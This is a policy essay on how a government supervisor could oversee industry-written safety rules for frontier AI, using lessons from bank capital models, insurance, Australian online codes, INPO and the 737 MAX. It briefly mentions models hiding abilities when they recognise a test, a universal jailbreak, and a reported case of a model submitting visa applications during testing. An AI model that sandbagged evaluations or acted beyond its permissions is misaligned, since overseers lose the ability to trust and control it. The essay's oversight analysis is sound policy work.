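In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed on two kinds of floor. An input floor sets a minimum for the estimates that go into a model. For example, a bank can no longer put a company's chance of default below 0.05 percent. An output floor limits how much a bank can reduce its required capital by using a model. Once it applies in full, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives.

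The German figures suggest that the output floor is much more useful than the input floor. In the group with the worst underestimates, the average estimate was 0.06 percent, so an input floor of 0.05 percent would have changed little. The standard method usually required €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to a company. If the output floor had applied to that group of loans alone, it would have required €5.80, close to the €6.10 required based on the true default rate. But the floor applies to the whole bank, so a bank can still offset low figures on some loans with high ones on others.

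Supervisors also started checking models more closely. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

The United States plans to stop using most of these models. A March 2026 proposal would require the largest banks to use standard methods for credit risk and for operational risk, which includes fraud and system failures. The law firm Orrick (2026) says the change would affect banks with at least $700 billion in assets. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* on December 1 that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision expected a final vote by the end of the year.

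Banks could still use their own models for trading risk. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would add a standard method as a "credible fallback". The exception makes sense because a bank can compare a trading model's forecast with the actual result every day. Under the Basel rules, the model forecasts a daily loss that actual losses should exceed on about one trading day in 100, or two or three times a year. If they exceed it more than 12 times in a year, the trading desk must go back to the standard method, even if no one has proved bad faith.

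Simple rules can also encourage risky lending. Before Basel II, every loan in a broad category needed the same capital, so banks had a reason to make the riskiest ones. Behn and his co-authors still prefer simpler rules. They doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. Their later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), recommends strong capital requirements and simple limits, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets.

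### Where AI is different

A frontier developer is in much the same position as the German banks, because a lower estimate of the danger means cheaper safeguards. But an AI supervisor would lack most of what helps insurance supervisors find mistakes.

The biggest gap in applying this approach to AI is the lack of a loss record. To show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that companies fail no more than once in 200 years, a supervisor would need about 600 company-years without a failure. Three hundred similar insurers could supply that in two years if their failures were unrelated, but a dozen frontier developers would need fifty years, and their AI models would have changed completely by then. Insurance supervisors can also check an insurer's risk model against the smaller losses that happen every year. A comparable record may build up for AI's role in cyberattacks, which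 are common and cause measurable financial losses. For engineered pandemics, developers can count how often their safeguards fail, but nobody knows how often a failure would lead to an attack. Insurers that wanted to police developers through premiums would have the same difficulty.

Capital also makes mistakes tolerable in finance. If an insurer underestimates storm damage, its capital covers the loss, and if the capital runs out, a guarantee fund usually pays at least part of the claims. A 1-in-200 standard makes sense when failure is this limited, but it would be reckless for an AI catastrophe. If each of twelve developers had an independent 1-in-200 chance of causing one in any year, the chance of at least one would be about 6 percent a year and 45 percent over a decade. AI therefore needs a much stricter standard than insurance, even though the evidence that anyone meets it is much weaker.

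Insurance departments can also hire actuaries, who pass common exams, use shared methods and can face professional discipline for signing a misleading opinion. AI safety testing has no such profession yet.

The claim that government can supervise specialists without matching their expertise is therefore only partly right. A supervisor needs people who can find the faults in a model, even if they could not build one, and some result to check the company's estimate against.

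### What an AI supervisor could copy

Benchmark portfolios would be fairly easy to adapt. The supervisor could have every developer run its safeguard tests on the same reference model, in which its staff had planted weaknesses. If one developer found 18 of 20 and another found 7, the supervisor would know how much to trust a clean result from each, even without a loss record. Developers should file their results before seeing anyone else's. Plosser and Santos warn that when regulators compare banks, a bank may report what it expects the others to report.

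The use test would also apply to AI. A developer should base its proposal on the same tests it uses to decide which employees may work with the model and which customers may buy it. The supervisor should also see the sales material, which might reveal as much as the German interest rates did. Suppose the developer of the virus model told drug companies that it could replace an experienced virologist, but told the supervisor that it gave little help to novices. Both statements could be true, since a novice may not know what to ask, but the developer should have to show that they are.

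A rule like the output floor would limit how far a developer's own evidence could reduce its duties. The developer of the virus model would have to keep a minimum level of protection against theft and let outside testers attack its safeguards, however good its test results were.

The strict default is the most valuable feature to copy. An insurer without an approved model has to use the standard formula, but AI has no such formula, because nobody knows a set of safeguards that is always enough. The default would have to restrict the model's use instead. If the virus model reaches the milestone before release, the developer should not release it until the developer's proposal has passed the supervisor's first check. If the developer discovers the ability in a model already on sale, it should switch off detailed biology answers for everyone except vetted researchers. If that fails, the supervisor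 should be able to have the model withdrawn.

The default should apply automatically and stay in place if the supervisor misses a deadline. A developer that filed late or filed a poor proposal would then lose sales while it tried again, and the supervisor could protect the public without first writing a better proposal itself. Many insurance filings, like FINRA's rules, instead take effect if the supervisor misses its deadline.

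Deciding how strict the default should be is harder. If it is too lenient, developers will accept it and propose nothing. If it is so strict that it shuts down products unrelated to the danger, officials will look for reasons not to apply it. Basel II encouraged banks to develop their own models by setting slightly lower capital requirements, on average, for banks that used them, but this also gave banks a reason to understate their risks. An AI developer with an approved proposal should likewise get something better than the default, such as permission to serve ordinary biology students, but only if it has passed tests written and graded by others.

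## What the government supervisor would check and decide

Under the illustrative timetable, the supervisor has 45 days to decide on the virus rule. Its officials could judge much of the file without knowing how to train a model or grow a virus. This kind of review can rarely confirm that a rule is good, though it can reveal a bad one. The 2026 plans differ on how much testing the government should do itself.

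### Questions for generalists and for specialists

Suppose the law forbids developers to release a model that significantly raises the chance of a mass-casualty attack. A lawyer or an economist on the supervisor's staff could ask four questions about the virus rule:

- Does it meet the goal in the law? The rule limits how often safeguards fail in tests, but the law is about attacks. The industry body has to explain why up to 1,000 dangerous answers in a million attempts would not make an attack significantly more likely.
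- Does evidence support each step of the argument? The developer's safety case depends on filters that work, files that thieves cannot copy and quick repairs. If the file contains thousands of test results for the filters but only a promise about repairs, the official can send it back.
- Do rivals or outside experts dispute it? If a virologist objects that the definition of failure leaves out the hardest step in making the virus, the industry body should have an answer. Silence from other developers means less, because a lax rule may suit them all.
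- Can anyone check compliance? A duty to close a jailbreak "within a week" is hard to enforce unless the rule specifies whether the week starts when a user reports the jailbreak or when the company confirms it.

Other questions need people who can work with the model or know the science:

- Are the secret prompts as hard as those a skilled attacker would use?
- Did the testers give the model enough computing time and software to reveal what it can do?
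- Did the model recognize the test and hide its ability?
- Where do novices get stuck when they try to make this virus, and would any answer marked as harmless get them past that point?
- Could the attackers listed in the file steal the model?

For the virus rule, the question about novices is probably the hardest to find staff for, because it requires a virologist with a security clearance. Without such a virologist, an official could easily accept a definition of failure that leaves out the most useful kind of help.

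Even checking the developer's marking takes specialists. Suppose the rule requires 4,750 tests with no more than one failure, and the developer's staff wrongly mark two dangerous answers as harmless. If the supervisor's virologists re-mark 300 answers chosen at random, they have only about a 12 percent chance of finding either error. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to re-mark nearly 3,700. A sample of 300 would very probably reveal careless marking, such as errors in 1 percent of the answers. But a developer close to the pass mark could pass by hiding only one or two failures, so people who do not work for it should mark the whole test.

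### Five powers

Once it has reviewed the file, the supervisor needs more choices than yes or no.

| Power | When it would suit the virus rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The file answers both the general and the technical questions | A mistake applies to every developer |
| Return | No evidence supports the promise of quick repairs | Industry can stall by sending another weak draft |
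| Amend | The week for closing jailbreaks has no starting point | Officials may change wording they do not fully understand |
| Order a proposal by a deadline | Developers have found a danger that no rule covers | Industry may meet the deadline with a poor draft |
| Impose a backstop rule | The second draft is no better than the first | Officials need time and expertise to write it |

Existing supervisors have different combinations of these powers. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard but, as Thomas points out, cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of any SRO it supervises, though it rarely does. Thomas would give the AI supervisor both powers.

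Amendment is politically the riskiest of the five. Thomas worries that a politicized supervisor could use it to take over the drafting, but some courts have suggested that the Constitution requires a supervisor to have this power. He would limit edits to subjects listed in the statute, require the supervisor to give reasons and let the courts review disputes. It would also make sense for the supervisor to amend only faults that an official can fix with confidence, such as a missing date, and to send back a draft whose test is badly designed.

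### Australia's online safety codes

Australia has used all of these powers except amendment to regulate its internet industry. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for eight kinds of online service. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, can make a code binding by registering it, but only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". She explains in eSafety's *LOG 129 Document Set* (2025) that she cannot draft or amend a code. If a code she has requested falls short, she can write an industry standard to replace it, according to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024).

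The first codes covered the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. The *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* records that the eSafety Commissioner asked for them in April 2022 and later extended the deadline from September to November. In February 2023 she sent the associations her preliminary objections, and they submitted improved drafts on March 31. On May 31 she accepted five codes, rejected two and postponed a decision on the code for search engines.

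eSafety said it rejected the code for apps, websites and file storage because the code did not require services such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive to detect known images of child sexual abuse. It rejected the code for messaging, dating and online games because that code did not require email services and some partially encrypted messaging services to detect them. The search code became outdated while it was being drafted, because search companies announced that they would build generative AI into their products. Inman Grant gave the industry four weeks to revise it.

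| | Five accepted codes | Search engine code | Two rejected codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on May 31, 2023 | Accept | Return for revision | Replace with standards |
| Final rule registered | June 16, 2023 | September 12, 2023 | June 21, 2024 |
| Rule in force | December 16, 2023 | March 12, 2024 | December 22, 2024 |

The search code that eSafety sent back was registered 104 days after the decision, while replacing the two rejected codes took 387 days. The replacements took longer partly because the law required eSafety to consult the public on its own drafts. Services covered by the rejected codes therefore went about a year longer without binding duties than services whose codes passed. An industry that expects a strict rule could gain time by submitting a weak draft, though nobody has shown that the associations planned this.

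That delay would be much more serious for AI. Nearly 19 months passed between the rejections and the standards taking effect, and AI models would pass about three milestones on the illustrative calendar in that time. The strict default copied from insurance would therefore have to stay in force while the supervisor wrote its backstop rule.

The Australian case is an encouraging sign that a generalist can find gaps in industry codes. Inman Grant could see that the codes let large services avoid using a detection system without having to build a better one herself. But she also knew that a remedy existed, because companies had been matching uploaded files against databases of known abuse images for years. An AI supervisor will often have to judge safeguards that nobody has used before.

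The standards gave eSafety powers over some AI companies too. eSafety's *Industry standards to tackle worst-of-the-worst online content a key step closer* (2024) lists duties for generative AI services that lack controls against producing the most harmful material. In November 2024 eSafety told ClothOff, which uses AI to make fake nude images from photographs, that the new standard probably covered it, according to eSafety's *LOG 141 Document Set* (2025). Companies that keep breaking a code or standard can face penalties of nearly A$700,000 a day. In 2025 the British company behind several similar services blocked Australian users after a formal warning from eSafety.

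A second set of codes, meant to keep children away from pornography and other unsuitable material, went more smoothly. Inman Grant asked for them in July 2024. eSafety first registered three of the nine, and *Australia’s digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025) announced that she had registered the others in September 2025. She did not have to write a standard this time. The earlier rejections may have made her threat to write one more credible, although the two sets of codes are hard to compare because they dealt with different problems.

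The Australian government's *Strengthening online safety for Australians* goes further. It backs a "digital duty of care" that would require platforms to manage the risks of harm from their services, including risks that no code mentions.

### British bank supervision before 2008

A supervisor also has to keep asking questions after it approves the rules. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the best-known advocate of principles-based supervision. It had 11 broad principles for companies, such as treating customers fairly, alongside several thousand pages of detailed rules. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) explains that the FSA trusted large banks' managers to make sensible business decisions and mostly checked that the banks had the right structures and procedures.

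Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, raised much of its money on financial markets rather than from customers' deposits. Those markets seized up in August 2007, and in September its customers rushed to withdraw their savings. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* describes this as the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

The FSA was supposed to monitor Northern Rock on a "close and continuous" basis. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that the FSA's internal auditors found supervisors had held only eight such meetings with the bank between January 2005 and August 9, 2007. Five of the eight took place on one day, and two were by telephone. From January 1 to August 9, 2007, supervisors met each of the five largest retail banks an average of 43 times.

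Until February 2007 the teams responsible for Northern Rock mainly supervised insurance companies. They did not have to send the FSA's risk panels any developed financial analysis, so the panels could not see how much Northern Rock's funding differed from that of other banks. An economist with no knowledge of the bank's computer models could have asked what would happen if the markets stopped lending to it. The FSA had the staff to ask this but did not make sure anyone did.

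In its response, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, the FSA stressed that better supervision might not have saved the bank. The Treasury Committee mainly blamed the directors for a reckless business model, but also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty.

Black thinks the FSA's problem was arguably that it had not applied its principles enough. Its consumer division used the same approach as its bank supervisors but was much tougher. The division enforced the principle of fair treatment by setting six outcomes, and companies had to send people posing as customers to check their own sales staff. When companies offered surveys of satisfied customers as evidence, the FSA objected that customers could be happy with an unsuitable product because they could not judge it. An AI supervisor should be just as skeptical if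 a developer argues that its model must be safe because few users have complained.

Politics explains some of the difference between the two divisions. British politicians worried that strict supervision would drive investment banking from London to New York, but consumer business could not move so easily. Lord Turner, who chaired the FSA after the crisis, told Parliament that all the political pressure had been for a lighter touch. American AI officials face a similar argument about the race with China. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the Trump administration has publicly resisted "an FDA for AI" because it does not want to slow American companies down.

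After Northern Rock, the FSA set a minimum number of supervisors for each major company and created a group of specialists to review their work. It started judging the results of companies' decisions as well as their procedures. Hector Sants, its chief executive, admitted that a "principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles".

An AI supervisor could adopt the minimum staffing and the internal reviews from the start. Black notes that every major style of financial regulation, including detailed rules, failed at least once in the crisis, so Northern Rock does not show that only detailed rules work. She also warns that if a regulator punishes every small mistake in interpreting a principle, companies will demand detailed rules to protect themselves.

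### Plans for government testing

Critics of co-regulation argue that the government has to examine the models itself. ARI proposes that federal teams test every covered developer's models while a separate team inspects its safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams at the largest banks. Examiners would check whether a developer is following its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers might eventually do much of the compliance checking, but ARI would never let them decide what is good enough.

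ARI expects the government to run short of examiners' time rather than expertise. If private verifiers took on more work, federal staff would still do some examinations for each type of danger, which would keep their skills current and let them check the verifiers' results. If the standards missed a danger, senior officials could order a developer to halt work or withdraw a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

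OpenAI's proposal would also require government testing, but with much weaker consequences. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to finish its tests. OpenAI's deadline addresses a reasonable concern by preventing an understaffed agency from holding up useful products indefinitely. But it makes the public bear the risk when tests run late, and Congress could weaken the whole system without changing the law, by cutting CAISI's budget.

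Anthropic's aviation-style plan has a reputation as the toughest. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government to have the legal power to block or deter dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

Anthropic's written framework is more cautious. Each developer would first hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review. Government testing might later supplement or replace this work. Anthropic offers several options for the power to block a model and accepts that policymakers could start with something lighter. Under one option, the agency could act only if the developer had not completed the required reports, the evaluation was inadequate, or the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The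 agency's own view of the risk would not be sufficient grounds, so a private evaluator paid by the developer could have more influence over the release than the government's own scientists. To reduce the risk that companies will shop for lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

The Federal Aviation Administration relies on manufacturers' employees for much of its certification work, so following the aviation model would not by itself settle who does the testing.

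These plans make a convincing case that the supervisor needs its own testers, but a less convincing one against industry drafting, because government testers could examine the virus model just as well under a rule that industry had drafted. If the testers attacked the safeguards for two weeks and found an obvious weakness that the draft's secret prompts had missed, the supervisor would have a much better reason to reject the draft than any doubt a lawyer could raise from the file.

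Testers can estimate how often the safeguards fail, but Congress and the supervisor have to decide what failure rate the public should accept and what benefits would justify it.

### CAISI, the SEC or a new agency

The Treasury plan would reportedly make the SEC the supervisor, while Thomas and OpenAI would build on CAISI. Thomas also considers a new agency.

| | CAISI | SEC | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|
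| Staff | Has the core technical expertise but has not been a regulator | Has unmatched experience with SROs but lacks the expertise to evaluate models | Would have to recruit both kinds of staff |
| Security clearance | Needs classified computers and help from security agencies | Lacks the clearance system needed for cyber and biological tests | Would have to build a system |
| Independence | Part of a department that promotes industry | The president can dismiss its leaders | Could start without ties to industry, but the president could dismiss its leaders |
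| Time needed | Congress would have to expand its powers | Already operating | Could take years to set up |

Thomas argues that formal independence is irrelevant to the choice of supervisor because the president has power over every agency. He would move CAISI's model testing out of NIST and make it the core of a supervisor within the Commerce Department. NIST, which is not a regulator, would keep the work on technical standards, international coordination and foreign models.

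Thomas accepts that Commerce traditionally promotes industry but expects any supervisor's attitude to depend on which party is in power. That seems to understate the problem, because the department has a duty to promote business under every president. Britain took offshore safety away from its energy department after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster for much the same reason. If the supervisor stays in Commerce, Congress should at least give it a separate budget and make public safety its only mission.

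OpenAI's suggestions would help with staffing and clearance. OpenAI would let CAISI hire quickly at competitive pay, as the government did for its CHIPS semiconductor program, and bring in engineers temporarily. Security agencies would provide experts and data on weapons and cyberattacks. CAISI would also get access to classified computers that can run frontier models. Without them, a virologist with a security clearance might have nowhere to test models on the most sensitive questions.

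CAISI looks like the best place to start, because it could learn to review rules more easily than the SEC could acquire scientists and classified laboratories. The SEC could lend it staff who have spent years reading FINRA's proposals and know how an industry body makes a weak rule look strict.

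## Checking compliance and punishing breaches

Suppose the final virus rule requires a developer to switch off detailed biology answers for ordinary users if it cannot fix a general jailbreak within 24 hours. An outside researcher reports a jailbreak on Monday morning. The developer's engineers confirm it but cannot fix it, and managers leave the answers on until Thursday morning because an important customer is trying out the product. By then the company has broken the rule for two days. Whether anyone else finds out depends on how the industry body checks its members.

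### Four kinds of check

Self-attestation, in which a company states that it has complied, costs almost nothing. Google would require it before each materially new model. The manager who signs may not know about a breach, or may have approved it. A signature is still worth having because it makes one person responsible. Congress should make it a crime to lie to the industry body in such a statement, as it already is to lie to a federal agency.

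A procedural audit would catch the breach if the auditor compared the time of the researcher's report with the time of the shutdown. But Google would give auditors a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, to protect companies' secrets, and a model card does not show when engineers learned of a jailbreak. Even with full access, an auditor who sampled 50 of the year's 1,000 incident records would have a 5 percent chance of including the right one. A yearly audit would also come about six months after the breach on average, by which time models would have reached another milestone on the illustrative calendar.

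Google would let companies respond to an auditor's findings and plan repairs before the report became final, and the final report would go to the industry body in confidence. Companies will probably be more open with an auditor on those terms. But if the final report leaves out problems the company has already fixed, the industry body cannot tell whether the company has lapsed repeatedly. The auditor should therefore also have to file the first draft, and the supervisor should get both versions.

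In a substantive audit, auditors judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compares two pieces of legislation from this year. Under Illinois's SB 315, auditors check whether a company follows its own framework. Under the federal draft that later became the House's FRONTIER Act, they would also judge whether its measures were adequate against catastrophic risks and recommend changes. The early draft did not seem to require the company to make those changes.

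Some developers already invite outsiders to do this kind of testing. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, and that METR, an independent evaluator, had a month's access to unreleased models at four companies. Yet even testers this good might miss the two-day breach if they arrived a month later, because the company would have closed the jailbreak by then and its safeguards might pass.

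Under continuous inspection, examiners work inside the company and can read its incident log as staff write it, so they would see a missed deadline as it happened. The SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill, would place government evaluators inside developers to test models before internal or external use, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two rival bills rely on private verifiers. An outside auditor is most likely to check a model too late when the developer is using it internally. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted by Transformer, noted that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew of it.

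| Check | Chance of finding the two-day breach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Low, unless the signer is honest and well informed | Anything the signer does not know or wants to hide |
| Procedural audit | Fair, if the auditor can search the incident records | A weak framework that the company follows faithfully |
| Substantive audit | Low, once the company has closed the jailbreak | Lapses between tests |
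| Continuous inspection | High | Events that staff keep out of the records, and problems that inspectors have got used to |

An AI industry body would have a dozen members at most, so it could afford to keep examiners at each one. It would still need separate teams to attack the safeguards, because examiners reading logs will not find a jailbreak that nobody has reported.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

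The federal government currently relies on a voluntary promise. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists the other signatories: Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, and Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft (Stan, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026).

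Each company promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They would cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems on their own.
- An internal team would make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator would assess whether the controls "are operating as intended".
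- An independent committee of the board of directors would oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and the auditors.

Singh (2026) reported in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The accord has no legal force and sets no penalty for breaking it. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, so breaking a public promise carries some legal risk, but a company can avoid that risk by promising little. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord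 to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had committed to them. It also quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the year's hacking incidents.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the White House's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and colleagues reported the next day that the companies had until December 31 to hire auditors. Stan (2026) gave the full list of dates on December 6 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

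| Layer | Commitment and date | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | Each company's standards are its own |
| Internal team | Form it by December 31 | Management can overrule it |
| External auditor | Hire one by December 31 | No date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by January 31 to review compliance | Only an aim |

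An auditor who asks whether controls work "as intended" is doing a procedural audit, because the company decides what it intends. Gadinis had identified this problem twelve days before the signing, when he argued that frontier AI needs both auditors and a written standard for them to check against. The January deadline may produce six standards, in which case passing an audit would not show that one company is as safe as another.

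The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by a working auditor, argues that careful firms need rules to keep careless ones from undercutting them. Desai (2026), chief executive of another audit firm, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Both firms would gain from stricter rules, but the worry is reasonable. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose their auditors at all.

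The task force has also dealt with one incident. In October a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that this prompted the task force's first action. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The model's behavior affected the government directly in this case, but in the virus example the government would have to wait for someone to tell it.

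### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry has inspected its own plants for more than forty years. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny blamed poor training and complacency more than faulty equipment, and urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). No government body supervises INPO, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the same plants directly.

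About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20, including experienced staff from other utilities, to a plant for two weeks. The team reads procedures and watches people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but discusses them at a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives, none of whom wants the lowest rating. A poor rating also costs money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers it when setting premiums for damage to the plant.

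Joseph Rees, a political scientist, wrote the main independent study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement. Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to one or two a year in 1990. The NRC was also tightening its rules during those years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

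The case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests that peer pressure depends on the regulator. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control room operators were sleeping on duty, and shut the plant down. INPO's president then sent the utility a scathing assessment, and its two most senior executives soon left.

Industry and government inspectors can also miss the same danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal liner to hold in the pressure. During the years it took for the damage to develop, INPO's teams visited the plant, and the NRC's permanent on-site inspectors saw signs of the leak but didn't understand what they meant.

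An AI body would share one of INPO's advantages, because a disaster at one developer would hurt them all. But utilities in 1979 mostly sold power in separate territories and had few secrets from one another. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a safety institute like INPO for offshore drilling, but recognized that oil companies would be much more protective of their technology than utilities were. OpenAI would be unlikely to let a Google engineer spend two weeks reading its training records. The AI body would therefore need permanent examiners and perhaps people who had left the industry, so it would lack some of the current knowledge that makes INPO's teams useful.

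INPO's record gives some support to Google's case for confidential reports, since plant staff speak more freely to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. But the NRC also inspects the plants, publishes its findings and can close a plant, and Google's plan includes no equivalent second set of inspectors.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows how much of a regulator's work can pass to a company's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. The FAA itself appointed these employees at Boeing until 2009, when Boeing took over choosing and managing them. Boeing eventually had about 1,500 of them, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. By November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

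Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS to move the tail's horizontal stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements for airline pilots said they did not.

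The majority staff of the House Transportation Committee reported the same year that at least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had known about a troubling simulator test, and found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In the 2012 test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

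Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA could not do without it. The FAA could not have hired 1,500 more engineers quickly. Congress kept delegation in the law it passed that December, but required the FAA to resume approving the individual employees and barred managers from interfering with them.

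A developer could test a model in May, train it further in June and release it in July based on the May results, just as Boeing strengthened MCAS after analyzing a weaker version. The virus rule should therefore require the file to be reopened after any further training that could affect the biology results, and one official should see all the changes.

The safety officers Thomas would have each developer appoint could easily end up like Boeing's authorized employees, who knew the most but depended on the company for their pay. Licensing would give the officers something to lose by keeping quiet. The industry body could set an exam, as FINRA does for stockbrokers, and withdraw the license of any officer who signed a false statement. Developers should also need the supervisor's approval to dismiss an officer. Officers should have to tell the examiners whenever management overrules them, a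 duty Braithwaite proposed for compliance directors in 1982.

### From the first report to the last appeal

In the virus example, the researcher who reported the jailbreak would probably try it again on Wednesday and notice that it still worked. She and the developer's employees should be able to report this directly to the industry body. FINRA set up a whistleblower office only after it missed Bernie Madoff's fraud, and Thomas wants the AI body to have strong whistleblower protection from the start. The developer should also have to report itself. California gives large developers 15 days to report a serious incident, which is far too long for a jailbreak that anyone can use.

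If the biology answers were still on, the body would first order the company to turn them off. This is a safety measure rather than a punishment, so it should not wait for proof of fault. Examiners would then order the company to preserve its records. They would read the original logs instead of a summary, and interview the engineers and managers separately. They would need to find out when the company confirmed the jailbreak, who decided to leave the answers on, and how many users got dangerous help.

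The company should then correct more than the one jailbreak. It would have to review earlier incidents for the same delay, find the accounts that had used the jailbreak, and change its procedures so that the answers switched off automatically after 24 hours. Examiners would test the new switch themselves.

Thomas's article from April proposes fines, temporary suspension of a model and, in extreme cases, barring the developer from operating. Under such a scale of penalties, a company that reported its own two-hour delay might get a warning. The two-day breach was deliberate, so it would justify a fine and a period with examiners on site. If managers had also altered the logs, the body could bar them from the industry and suspend the model's biology functions until new managers were in place. A developer that released a model without doing the required tests would face penalties near the top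 of the scale from the start.

The fine has to be larger when the chance of getting caught is smaller. If leaving the answers on earned the company $10 million a day, it gained $20 million over the two days of the breach. If examiners catch one in four such breaches, the fine must exceed $80 million ($20 million ÷ 0.25) to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. If continuous inspection caught four in five, a fine just over $25 million would be enough. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which would not deter this breach even if examiners caught it every time.

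Fines also tempt the body that collects them. Thomas acknowledges complaints that FINRA has a conflict of interest in spending money from its own penalties, and suggests that Congress address this in the statute. The simplest solution is to send the money to the Treasury. Thomas would also consider giving people under investigation protections like those of the Fifth Amendment, which they lack in FINRA cases. Such protections seem fair for individuals, who could lose their careers, but the company should not be able to use them to withhold logs.

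A brokerage that loses a FINRA case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. An appeal to the SEC usually puts a fine or suspension on hold, but not an expulsion. An AI developer could put off paying a fine until its appeal is decided, but any restriction on its model should stay in force unless a judge lifts it. Otherwise the developer could keep selling a dangerous model for months by appealing.

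The examiners who build a case should not also decide it. The Cato Institute argues against putting standard-setting, inspection, adjudication and penalties all inside one nominally private organization. The supervisor could choose hearing officers to decide contested cases, while the examiners stayed with the industry body. The supervisor also needs the power to act alone, because an industry body with so few members may find it awkward to punish a company that pays a large part of its budget. Thomas suggests that the supervisor could sue to suspend a model if the industry body failed to act, much as the SEC can bring its own cases against brokers.

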